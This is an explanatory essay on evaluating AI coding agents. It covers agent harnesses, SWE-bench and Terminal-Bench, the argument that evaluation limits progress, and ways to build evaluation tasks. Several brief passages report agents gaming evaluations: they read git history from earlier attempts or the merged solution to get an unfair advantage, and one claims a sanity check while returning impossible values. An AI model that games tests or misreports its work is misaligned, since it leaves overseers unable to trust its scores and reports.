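# Evaluation as the bottleneck for AI coding agents: the case for it, the practice and the costs

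## What a coding agent is and how it is evaluated

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A programmer types a request, and the agent works through the project's files until it has a change to hand over. Developers check how good such changes are with an evaluation, or eval, which is a set of tasks with a procedure for running an agent on them and scoring what it produces. A benchmark is an evaluation, often a published one, that people use to compare models or agents. Some teams that build coding agents now argue that weak evaluation holds them back more than model size does.

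### The model and the harness

A language model by itself turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file. The software around it that makes it an agent is called the harness, or scaffold. The harness consists of the prompts, the tools, the code that manages what the model receives as input, and the loop.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) of OpenAI describes how that loop works in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the working directory and the agent's permissions, and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The harness executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message instead of another call. One request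 can take hundreds of calls, and each one makes the prompt longer. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long.

A harness's developers choose every part of it, including which tools exist, what an error message looks like, and what is dropped from a long history. Different choices would change the same model's chance of success on the same task, so a score measures the model and the harness together. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates an agent is "evaluating the harness and the model working together".

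How much the harness matters is less settled. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports large differences between results for the same model in different harnesses on one popular coding benchmark. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran two models on a private set of coding tasks, each under its vendor's own harness and under a neutral one, and could not detect an average advantage for either harness. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness, though it tested everyday computer tasks and not programming specifically. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) compared three open-source harnesses and found fairly small differences in how many tasks a model solved, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) per solved task. A result that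 names only the model can therefore omit most of what determines the cost, even when the harness has little effect on the score.

An evaluator therefore has to decide what to hold fixed. Epoch AI recommends one standard harness for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the most that current systems can do. In *Lecture 12* of his course on training language models, Lambert warns that developers train frontier models in their own harnesses, so testing them in a different harness understates what they can do. Arjmandi's result suggests that this does not always happen. Running each model in its own product avoids the problem, but then a difference in score could come from the model or the harness.

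### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic illustrates the parts of an evaluation with an invented task in which the agent has to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

A *task* is a single test case, made up of an instruction, a starting environment and a criterion of success. Here the instruction is to fix the bypass, and the environment contains the faulty code. Harbor, an open-source framework for running such tests, stores each task as a directory. According to Harbor's *Overview*, the directory holds the instruction, a recipe for building the environment, a test script, settings and a reference solution, which is a known correct answer. The agent does not need this solution, but the task's author needs it to show that the task can be solved and that the tests accept a correct answer.

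The *evaluation harness* is the software that runs the whole test from end to end, and it is separate from the agent's own harness. It starts a new container for each attempt, which is an isolated, disposable computing environment with the project already installed. Without a fresh container, leftover files or full memory from an earlier attempt may make later ones fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Leftovers can also help the agent. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the git history, the log of changes to the code, from previous attempts.

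The evaluation harness then passes the instruction to the agent, which starts a *trial*, one attempt by an agent at one task. In a trial on the login task, the agent might search the project for the code that handles passwords, open the file, and find that the comparison never runs when the field is empty. It adds a check and runs the existing tests. It then tries a request with no password field at all, which still gets through, so it edits the file again and reports that it has fixed the problem. The evaluation harness saves the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results in a full record called the *transcript*.

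The closing report is only the agent's claim, so success depends on the *outcome*, which is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the login, the outcome is the final code and how it handles an empty password.

The *grader* decides whether the trial succeeded. Graders can be tests, rules, another model or a person, and one task can have several. In Anthropic's example, two tests check that the login rejects an empty password and a null one (no value at all). The example also has a model that judges code quality, programs that scan the code for errors, a check that the security log shows a blocked attempt, and a requirement that the agent used certain tools. Anthropic included all of these to show the range of graders, and says that most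 coding evaluations use tests for correctness and a model for quality. The tool requirement fits poorly with the same guide's advice to grade what the agent produced and usually not the steps it took.

The verdict is recorded as a number, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In Harbor, the test script must write this number to a file. The evaluation harness then shuts the container down, repeats the process for every other task, often running many at once, and combines the results. The most common summary is the pass rate, or pass@1, which is the share of tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the same agent can fix the login in one run and fail in the next. Evaluators therefore often run several trials per task and average them, so three successes in four trials would add 0.75 of a solved task to the total.

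### Grading an answer and grading a repair

Most earlier evaluations of language models were much simpler. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, needs only a prompt template that combines an instruction to answer with the question and four options, and a grader that looks for a letter in the response. Lambert recalls that almost everything that could go wrong in these older evaluations was in how the prompt was formatted.

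*Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway* (Khan, 2026), a talk about the coding agent Cline, compares asking how many toes a cat has with asking for a broken server to be fixed. To fix the server, an agent may read the repository, search documentation, install packages, change the configuration and run scripts before it replies. Many different repairs would be acceptable, and the grader has to check that the server now works and that the repair did not break something else. An early mistake, such as choosing the wrong file, can also affect every later step, which cannot happen in a test that ends after one reply.

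More can also fail for reasons outside the agent. If the environment lacks a package that the repair requires, the trial measures the setup instead of the agent. Time limits, memory and the software that serves the model can also affect the result. Lambert gives the example of Kimi K2, an open model. Three bugs in a popular serving program made more than four in five of its tool calls fail. Once developers fixed the bugs, nearly all the calls succeeded, although the model had not changed. Lambert concludes, "A score is a property of the whole system". A team usually sets out to change the model and the harness, and everything else has to stay constant for a comparison between two scores to be meaningful.

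### SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

Two public benchmarks have shaped how people test coding agents, and their formats differ in instructive ways.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users there file issues, which report a bug or ask for a feature. Programmers respond with pull requests, which propose changes for the project's maintainers to merge into the code. The researchers collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. They also removed tasks whose tests called functions introduced by the fix, because nobody could guess the names of those functions from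 the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

The agent gets the text of the issue and the project as it was before the fix, but not the tests. Afterward, the grader restores the old project, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the agent's changes and runs the tests. The fail-to-pass tests show whether the agent resolved the issue. The pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the human fix, show whether the agent broke anything. All of these tests must pass, and a test that produces no result counts as failed. The agent's code doesn't have to resemble the human fix, which on average changes 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000.

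In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues tested models rather than agents. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model had to write its whole change in one reply. Agents that explore the project for themselves came later, and the same grader worked for them because it checked only the resulting code. Many published results are now for SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks.

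Terminal-Bench covers work at a command line, a text interface for typing commands to a computer. Its first release had 80 handmade tasks, each with its own container, a solution that a human had checked, and tests. In one task, the agent has to build the Linux kernel from source code. In another, it has to fit two peaks in a light spectrum from a file that uses unexpected units. One agent looked for the peaks in the wrong place, announced a sanity check, and still returned impossible values, which illustrates why graders judge outcomes.

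No existing project has tests that could grade such tasks, so each task's author writes tests that inspect what the agent left behind. This makes the format more flexible than SWE-bench's, but also more dependent on the care of individual authors. By version 3.0, the results Terminal-Bench collected included database snapshots, formal proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores. That version also copies the agent's files into a second container for grading. This makes cheating harder and lets the maintainers correct a faulty test and regrade old work without paying to run the agent again. Since version 4.0, a change in the first number of a Terminal-Bench release has meant that users must rerun their trials, a change in the second that they need only regrade them, and a change in the third that old results still stand.

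Terminal-Bench publishes results for each pair of model and harness, such as a particular model in Codex or Claude Code. It also introduces Terminus, a deliberately plain agent whose only tool is a terminal that accepts keystrokes, to compare models without favouring any vendor's harness.

### Three uses of an evaluation

The most familiar use of evaluations is choosing a model. Anthropic says that when a new model appears, teams without evaluations face weeks of testing, while others can adjust their prompts and upgrade in days. Anthropic sells models and gains from quick upgrades, but the reasoning holds for any vendor's release. Public benchmarks help only partly with this choice. Khan says those available did not seem to reflect the daily work of Cline's users, so the company paid users who had agreed to share their work and turned it into tasks.

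An evaluation can also catch regressions, which are changes that damage something that used to work. To detect them, a team wants tasks that its agent passes nearly every time, so that any drop in the pass rate is a warning. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make it less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent's code worse, and the company withdrew it four days later. It was one of several changes that led to user complaints, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Users do many things that a regression suite's tasks don't test, so the suite can miss regressions that affect them.

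The third use is as a target for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the kinds of behaviour that earned high rewards more likely.

A task with an automatic grader supplies such a reward, so the same files can be used for both evaluation and training. The team behind Terminal-Bench was surprised to find people using it for reinforcement learning, and then built Harbor with that use in mind. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the SWE-bench format to seven programming languages, came with 1,632 tasks for evaluation and 4,723 instances to start a collection for training. The two sets have to stay separate, because a model's score on tasks it has trained on is a poor measure of how it would do on new ones. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues took their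 training examples from 37 projects that do not appear in the benchmark.

### An example: a team with 100 tasks

Suppose a small team maintains its own coding agent. The team has written 100 tasks based on its own code, each with an environment and tests, and has run the agent once on each. The agent solved 60, a pass rate of 60%. The team is now considering a new file-editing tool and a more expensive model.

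The tool would change only the harness. A model cannot edit a file directly, so it has to express the edit in a form the harness can carry out, for example by quoting the passage to replace and supplying the new text. If it misquotes the passage, the edit fails even when the intended change was right. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports gains for 15 models from changing only the edit tool. That is encouraging for the team, but it is one developer's test, on different tasks and in a different harness.

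Switching to the more expensive model would leave the harness unchanged but raise the price of everything the agent does. If the team made both changes at once and the agent solved more tasks, they couldn't tell which change was responsible, or whether the more expensive model had helped at all. Testing the tool alone, the model alone and then both together would take 300 more trials, at one per task. The combined run is useful even after the other two because an editing format that suits the current model may not suit its replacement.

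## The argument that evaluation, not model size, limits progress

The team with 100 tasks could compare an editing tool with a more expensive model only because it had already written the tasks. People who see evaluation as the main limit on coding agents think most teams lack such tasks. They often treat three independent claims as one, though each needs its own support. The *information claim* is that a team cannot improve an agent if it cannot tell which changes help. The *training claim* is that reinforcement learning improves whatever developers can score, so their choice of what to score determines what models become good at. The *resource claim* is that running evaluations now takes enough money and time to slow progress.

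### Telling good changes from bad ones

The information claim rests on two premises. The first is that agents are quick to change, since a developer can rewrite a prompt, add a tool or swap the model in an afternoon. The second is that people cannot see the effect of most changes just by using the agent for a while, because the effect is small or because the change helps on some tasks and hurts on others. If both premises hold, a team without evaluations has plenty of ideas but no way to tell which ones work.

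Anthropic holds this view. It says that when users complain that an agent got worse after an update, teams without evaluations are "flying blind" because they can only reproduce each complaint by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else broke. It also says that evaluations let teams upgrade to a new model in days instead of weeks. Lambert applies the argument to training, where developers use benchmark scores to choose the data mix, the training settings and which version of a model to release. A misleading benchmark can spoil all of those choices.

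The premise about invisible effects often fails for young agents, as Anthropic acknowledges, because early changes tend to have effects large enough to notice. Anthropic at first developed Claude Code through fast changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It added evals later, starting with narrow matters such as concision and file edits, and then covering over-engineering, where the agent builds more than the task needs. The team behind Bolt, another agent, started on evals only after its product was widely used. The information claim therefore applies mainly to agents that already work fairly well. Even for those agents, the evidence is a vendor's account of its own and its customers' experience, not a comparison of similar teams with and without evals.

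An evaluation can also fail to give a team the information it needs. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests whether a project's maintainers would merge an agent's change. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a version with larger tasks and stricter standards. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new one. Cognition's model, SWE-2, went from 4.6 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 to 21.6 points behind. A team choosing between those two on the older results would have seen little reason to pay for the stronger model.

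SWE-2 fell furthest of the six. This is consistent with Cognition having fitted it too closely to the earlier version of the benchmark, but doesn't prove it, because Muse Wonder 1.0 and Gemini 4 Argon, from other companies, fell almost as far. The wider spread shows that quite different models can look alike on a respectable benchmark, though it doesn't prove that version 2.0 is closer to what users experience.

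### Scoring decides what training improves

The training claim is based on the grader being the source of the reward in reinforcement learning. It also requires that training work on nearly any task with a usable score, and that the improvement not spread very far to unscored work. If it spread further, the choice of what to score would matter much less.

The best-known statement of this position is the essay *The Second Half* (Yao, 2025). Shunyu Yao, one of the researchers behind SWE-bench, was working at OpenAI when he wrote it. He argues that for decades the field rewarded new methods and treated tests as an afterthought. At the time, the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on its main test, a translation benchmark, had about 1,300. Yao thinks this preference was reasonable then, because a new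 method took insight and could serve many fields, whereas a benchmark usually copied something people already did.

Yao bases his view that things have changed on a short history of reinforcement learning. A learning system has an algorithm, an environment to act in, and priors, meaning what it knows before it starts. Researchers concentrated on the algorithm. OpenAI then put great effort into environments and built systems that mastered the video game Dota, but the skills did not transfer to other domains. Yao had the same problem in 2019 with text-based adventure games. His agent needed millions of training steps to get better at one game and could not apply the skill to the next.

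Yao argues that the missing piece was prior knowledge. A model trained on huge amounts of text has already learned that a dungeon is dangerous and that a chest may hold a weapon. If it can also reason in words before it acts, it can use that knowledge in a game that is new to it. Yao says this combination gave the field a single recipe for software engineering, competition mathematics and operating a computer, and that the algorithm turned out to be perhaps the least important part.

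If one recipe can raise almost any score, the hard decision is which score to raise, so Yao concludes that "evaluation becomes more important than training". He wants evaluations that drop unrealistic assumptions rather than harder exams, which he expects the recipe to solve too. Most current evaluations leave the agent alone between the instruction and the result, although real users answer questions and change their minds along the way. Most also treat tasks as independent, so an agent gets no credit for remembering the previous one, although a Google engineer gets better at fixing a codebase as she becomes familiar with it. Yao says academic researchers therefore lack a benchmark that would justify work on long-term memory.

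*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example of how a grader can leave an ability undeveloped. One task asks the agent to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints the same text as it would if every line went through the function, so a test of the output would pass both versions. The benchmark rejects the mixed version because a later change to the function would affect only part of the message. Training against the output test alone would reward both versions equally, so it would not teach the model to favor the cleaner one.

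Walden Yan, whom Turing Post lists among Cognition's founders, credits most of the progress in coding agents to progress in evals. His example is SWE-bench. Devin was the first agent to reach 13% on it, in 2024, and scores passed 75% within about two years. But Yan attributes that rise to reinforcement learning, so in his example training deserves at least as much credit as the benchmark.

The timing does not clearly show that the benchmark led to progress either. According to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, an interview with one of SWE-bench's creators, the field ignored SWE-bench when it appeared in October 2023, and it became the industry standard only after Devin's launch. A good test was therefore available for months before anyone had an agent that made it interesting. A standard benchmark can also stop being useful. In another Latent Space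 interview, an OpenAI researcher called SWE-bench Verified one of the field's "North Star" coding benchmarks and said that progress on it had stalled.

A remark by Yan supports the training claim better because it links a specific weakness to the lack of a suitable training environment. In TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Cognition's Walden Yan on building Devin* (2025), he says coding agents struggle to debug live systems. He explains that models get too little training on such work because real-time data and customers' behaviour are hard to simulate. This is still one developer's explanation, and live systems may also be harder to debug for reasons unrelated to training.

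### Paying for evaluation

The case for the resource claim comes from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article that promotes the EvalEval Coalition's shared format for evaluation results. Older question-and-answer benchmarks were easy to shrink because a small fraction of the questions ranked models in nearly the same order as the full set. Evaluators have found no comparable shortcut for agents' long trials, and repeating each trial for reliability multiplies the cost. For one leaderboard, running nine models on nine benchmarks once cost about $40,000.

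According to the same article, the cost of evaluation is still close to negligible for a frontier language model that costs $50 million to $100 million to train. The cost of running tests is therefore unlikely to hold back the largest labs. It is a burden for universities, government safety institutes and journalists who want to check the labs' results, and for small companies deciding how many changes they can afford to test. In some areas of scientific machine learning, where each evaluation means training new models from scratch, testing a design can cost more than training it once.

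Money also solves only part of the problem. A rich company can pay for more trials of its existing tasks, but Yao argues that those tasks leave out much of what matters in real work. Experienced maintainers spent more than 40 hours writing each FrontierCode task, working from their own projects, and there are far fewer such people than processors to rent.

### What the proponents sell

Most of the people making these arguments have a commercial interest in them. Anthropic sells models and Claude Code. Yao's employer at the time sold models. Cognition sells Devin, trains its own models and runs the benchmark on which it ranks them against competitors. Turing Post reports Cognition's own figure of more than $1 billion in annualized revenue. Snorkel AI sells data and evaluation services, and its *Why coding agents need better data, evals, and environments* (2026) argues that buyers need more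 of both.

The organizations making this argument have different interests. Cognition trains its recent models from another company's base models, so it benefits if customers believe that careful evaluation and further training matter more than the base model's size. It did, however, publish the FrontierCode 2.0 results, in which its own model came last of six. A lab with the largest models would benefit from the opposite belief, which makes Anthropic's support for evals a little more persuasive, although Anthropic also benefits from quick upgrades. EvalEval is asking people to share data in a free format, but its argument about cost doesn't depend on whether they do.

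### Measurement and ability

An evaluation helps improve an agent only when somebody has a change worth adopting or a training run to guide, so its value depends on the quality of the changes.

Suppose a team has ten possible changes to its agent. Five would each raise the agent's true success rate by one point, the other five would each lower it by one point, and the effects simply add up.

- If the team decides by tossing a coin, it adopts half of the good changes and half of the bad ones on average, and gains nothing.
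- If an evaluation classifies each change correctly 80% of the time, the team adopts four good changes and one bad one on average, and gains three points.
- If the team keeps the coin but has better ideas, so that each good change adds two points, it gains 2.5 points.
- With both the evaluation and the better ideas, it gains seven points, which is more than the two separate gains added together.

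Economists call inputs like these complements, because more of one raises the value of the other. The claim that evaluation matters more than the model therefore makes sense only as a claim about where to put the next week of work, and the best choice changes as the work proceeds. With the original ideas and an evaluation that is right 95% of the time, the team gains 4.5 points. Perfect evaluation would add only another half point, while doubling the value of the team's good ideas would add 4.75.

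Cognition's early experience with OpenAI's o1 models is consistent with this argument. *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* reports that scores on Cognition's internal benchmark rose meaningfully after the company replaced GPT-4o with the newer o1 models in key parts of Devin. The new models produced the gain, and the benchmark let Cognition see it before finishing the work needed to use o1 in its product.

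Some faults are obvious without a benchmark. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, Lynch (2026), a software developer, disagrees with both sides of this debate. He thinks that models now do most of the hard work and that the harness is the bottleneck. When he asked the agent OpenCode for a new feature in his file-sharing application, it divided the work into ten subtasks that could have run in parallel, then did them one after another. Lynch noticed this without a test suite, and a team with the same problem should probably fix it before writing more evaluation tasks. An evaluation would become useful when the team had two plausible fixes and could not tell which was better.

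The next week of work also depends on whether a team trains models. Both the information claim and the training claim bear on a lab's decisions. A product team that buys access to a model can use evaluation only for information, and it cannot make the model larger. When such a team says that evaluation limits it more than model size does, it is partly describing which of the two it can change.

Product companies can still influence training indirectly. Lu and colleagues have opened FrontierCode to all model developers, hoping that the labs will work on the qualities it measures. Cognition now also trains models, and *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company put its principles of good software engineering first into FrontierCode and then into a model's training. This work puts the training claim into practice, and it needed a capable base model.

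### Larger general models

Many AI researchers would doubt that careful work of this kind matters for long, because general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly overtaken improvements designed by hand. Researchers call this pattern the bitter lesson, after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Yao himself writes that a researcher's new method for a particular task might improve results by 5%, while OpenAI's next reasoning model improves them by 30% without aiming at the task.

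SWE-1.7, which Cognition released in July 2026 after months of specialised work, scored 42.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. Two months later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a new and larger base model from another developer, scored 44.2% before Cognition had trained it at all. Cognition's own training then raised the score to 50.0%, so the specialised work still helped. Size doesn't fully explain Kimi K3's initial result, because its developers had already given it extensive reinforcement learning on coding, which also requires tasks and graders.

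Yao responds by accepting the bitter lesson. If the general recipe will beat any clever method and any harder test of the usual kind, people should spend their time deciding what else to test. This seems right, within limits. The bitter lesson is a strong warning to a team that spends months tuning a harness around one model's weaknesses. It is a much weaker argument against building a set of good tasks, which the team can run again on the next model, at least until agents solve nearly all of them.

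The reply is weaker if general models also improve at things nobody measures. A lab could then be somewhat careless in choosing its tests and still get a better coding model. Epoch AI keeps an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The difference supports the view that one general advance in training can improve results on many tasks. It is poor evidence that size alone drives progress, since both groups of models could grow. The index also can't show whether models improved at work that benchmarks leave out.

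### Work that no program can check

The training claim therefore depends mainly on whether improvement spreads. Researchers study this by comparing verifiable tasks, where a program can check success, with open-ended ones, where somebody has to judge the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a large and growing gap between AI's performance on the two.

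A November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers some evidence. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of it. METR found that models were still improving exponentially on verifiable tasks but were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The coverage links this pattern to reinforcement learning, which has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply when success has no clear definition.

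That is what the training claim predicts, but there are other possible explanations. Judgment may be harder to learn, or people may disagree so much about open-ended work that the scores are unreliable. METR also found that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, so some improvement seems to carry over from tasks that are easier to score. The evidence fits a moderate version of the claim, in which leaving a kind of work unscored slows progress on it but doesn't stop it.

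A program can check whether a code repair works, but usually not whether it is the repair the user wanted. Cognition says today's models have trouble inferring what users intend, respecting unwritten constraints and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. A team whose users mostly complain about these failures has more to gain from new evaluations than one whose agent still fails ordinary tests.

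Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities do, and they do not conclude that evaluation is what holds AI back. Yao asks why AI has beaten so many exams but changed the economy so little, and blames evaluations that don't resemble real work. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, better evaluations could produce much better coding agents, but companies would still take years to reorganize around them. Narayanan has no obvious motive to play down evaluation, since he leads a Princeton team that works on the science of evaluating agents (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026).

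METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models might in time take over writing evaluations, which would loosen the constraint considerably.

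## Choosing and writing the tasks

Until models can design useful evaluations themselves, people have to decide what an evaluation should contain. Models can already do much of the work that follows, such as building environments and drafting tests.

### Writing the first tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, though teams often put off evaluation because they think they need hundreds. The checks that developers already make by hand before a release are a good source of tasks. Teams with users can also use their bug tracker and support queue, starting with the failures that hurt users most. A set this small can detect only large effects, which is enough early in an agent's development.

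Suppose a user complains that the agent renamed a setting in one file but left the old name in three others. To turn this into a task, a developer restores the project to its state before the user's original request and uses that request as the instruction. The developer then decides what the grader will check, such as whether the old name is gone from every file, the program starts and the existing tests still pass.

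The instruction has to cover everything the grader checks. If the grader tests whether users' old configuration files still load, the instruction must ask for that. Otherwise, a careful agent could fail for a reason it had no way to know. An audit of Terminal-Bench found tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location. Anthropic's standard is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on any attempt.

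Next, the developer writes a reference solution and runs the grader on the project with and without it. The solved project should pass and the untouched one should fail. If the untouched project passes, the grader is not testing the change. Anthropic adds that if a frontier model later fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

Some tasks should reward the agent for not acting. Anthropic learned this while adding web search to its Claude chatbot. Tests containing only questions that need a search would have favoured a model that searches for everything, so the team also included questions that don't need one, such as who founded Apple. Tests for a coding agent need the same balance, because a user who asks why a function is slow may want an explanation and no edit. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, tests separately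 for "eager editing". A grader for such a task can confirm that the files haven't changed. An agent that never did anything would pass, so these tasks are informative only alongside ones that require action.

Finally, the team sets some tasks aside as a held-out set. Developers who adjust a prompt until the agent passes 70 tasks may have fitted the prompt to those 70, and testing on 30 tasks that played no part in the tuning would show whether they had. Related tasks should stay in the same set, since a fix for one bug may also solve its near-duplicate. When Cursor built a router, which picks a model for each request, it used a held-out set to eliminate weak candidates. It then tested the remaining ones on live traffic, which it considers the most representative test. Once developers have read the failed transcripts from held-out tasks and fixed what they found, those tasks should move to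 the tuning set.

### Five sources of tasks

Public repository history, which SWE-bench uses, takes the least work to turn into tasks because scripts can do most of the conversion. Epoch AI considers SWE-bench realistic because the model sees what a maintainer would see. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that public tasks do not resemble the requests of Cursor's users. In two versions of SWE-bench, the median fix changes 7 to 10 lines and the typical description is 1,185 to 3,055 characters long. In CursorBench, Cursor's internal benchmark, the medians are 181 lines and 390 characters. Cursor has an interest in preferring its own benchmark, but these figures are simple counts. Public history also has a contamination problem, because the fixes are available to anyone who collects training data.

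A company's own code avoids most of that risk. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase* (Gaba, Mathur and colleagues) describes how Databricks, a data and AI company, built a benchmark from its own code in July 2026. The team chose recent, human-written pull requests that had good tests and touched only a few modules. They rewrote each description to state the problem and any constraints but not the solution, because even explaining why a fix is right makes the task too easy. They also removed the test files from the project. After the agent reported that it had finished, they put the tests back and ran every one that depended on the changed files.

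The team used scripts and AI to propose candidate tasks, then reviewed each one by hand. Some tests required an exact string, so people rewrote them to check behaviour. Some early scores looked too good, and the transcripts showed that agents could find the merged solution in the git history. The team then disconnected the working copy from the repository during each run.

Gaba and colleagues say that any team with a backlog of merged pull requests already has a benchmark. That is a slight overstatement, given how much they had to filter and rewrite. Their filters also excluded changes that arrived without tests and those written entirely by AI, which are a growing share of what companies merge.

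User sessions come closer to what people ask of an agent. Cline, as mentioned, paid users who had agreed to share their work. But a session is awkward raw material, because developers reveal what they want bit by bit and often discuss several things at once. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, automated the conversion with a system called SessionFarmer:

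1. A model reads the conversations that were open when the developer saved a change, and keeps only those in which it can point to messages or edits that led to the code.
2. It groups the changes into episodes with one goal each. The project before the episode becomes the starting environment, and the developer's final version becomes the reference solution.
3. An agent builds a container, searching the transcripts for tools that the developer had installed but the project doesn't list.
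4. Another agent writes a single instruction from all the requirements still in force at the end, and links each one to the point in the conversation that supports it.
5. A further agent writes the tests, since 57.9% of the developers' changes in the public version touched no test file.

In 87.6% of the tasks, the developer added or changed a requirement after the first message. Tasks built only from opening messages would therefore often differ from what the developer ended up wanting. The best combination of model and harness solved 39.3% of the 242 tasks in the public version. In a second set, made from a company's logs, the original developers endorsed more than 94% of the reconstructions they checked. The conversion does remove one difficulty, because the agent receives the requirements as a tidy list, while the developer's own agent had to draw them out over many messages.

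CursorBench takes its tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a tool named Cursor Blame traces committed code to the request that led to it, which gives Cursor both an instruction and an accepted answer. In one task, an engineer reports that a job succeeded on its second and third attempts but still ended with a "failed after 3 attempts" error. The agent has to compare the code with production logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a fault in a build tool that carries an old error into later attempts.

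That report can still meet Anthropic's standard. It is vague about the cause of the error but clear about the result, so two experts would agree on whether the error had gone away even if they disagreed about where to look. A request such as "make this page nicer" doesn't specify a clear result, so tests alone cannot grade it.

Tracing from committed code leaves out sessions that engineers abandoned, which probably include many of the agent's worst failures. A team can add those sessions by hand from complaints. Private tasks don't remove every doubt about contamination. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional interview, reports that Cursor's staff grew suspicious when Claude Fable 5 scored very well on CursorBench.

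Having experts write the tasks takes the most work. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues at Cognition asked maintainers of 36 open-source projects to choose the work, from chains of several pull requests or from free-form requests. Each maintainer wrote a short description and added the project's rules on testing and style, so the agent gets roughly the same information as a new human contributor. The maintainers also defined what they would refuse to merge, and these criteria became part of the grading. Cognition keeps the 150 tasks private.

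The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Source | Example | Realism | Labour | Contamination risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public repository history | SWE-bench | Real bugs, but small fixes and long descriptions | Low | High |
| A company's own code | Databricks | High for that company, though with rewritten requests | Moderate | Low while the code is private |
| Opted-in user sessions | Cline | High, across many users' projects | Moderate to high | Depends on whether the projects are public |
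| Sessions traced from committed code | CursorBench | High for one company's engineers, without abandoned work | Moderate | Low while the tasks are private |
| Tasks written by maintainers | FrontierCode | Real projects and strict standards, but selected requests | Very high | Low to moderate, since the projects are public |

For a team improving its own agent, private code and user complaints are the best place to start. Public tasks are still useful for checking that the evaluation harness works, because the team can compare its score with published ones.

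### Cognition's benchmark of 2024

In 2024, most coding benchmarks gave an agent one instruction and then left it alone. Cognition tried to be more realistic with its internal benchmark, cognition-golden, whose tasks were modelled on customers' use of Devin. Some involved production codebases with millions of lines. In one task, a simulated customer asks, in a message with typos, for a dashboard that displays measurements from a web address. Cognition set up a small server at that address whose numbers changed slightly every ten seconds, so a dashboard with pasted-in numbers would soon be out of date. Devin had full control of a Linux machine and had to install everything itself.

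A second model played the customer. Its instructions were to request a particular password if Devin asked about one, or after Devin delivered the result if it hadn't asked. The task therefore tested whether Devin could handle a new requirement late in the work, which a fixed instruction cannot test. An agent then logged in to the dashboard to grade Devin's work.

Cognition split the benchmark into tasks for training Devin and tasks for testing it. The production version of Devin scored 74.2% on tasks it had not seen in training. The benchmark included a simulated user before Yao complained in 2025 that evaluations leave out the user. This design also made each task a small software project, with a server, a simulated user and a grading agent that could each fail.

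### Capability and regression suites

A suite is a group of tasks with a common purpose. A capability suite contains work that the agent does badly, so its pass rate should start low. Anthropic also writes capability tasks for features that it expects a future model to manage. Running the suite on a new model shows which of those features it can now manage. A regression suite holds tasks that the agent already passes nearly every time.

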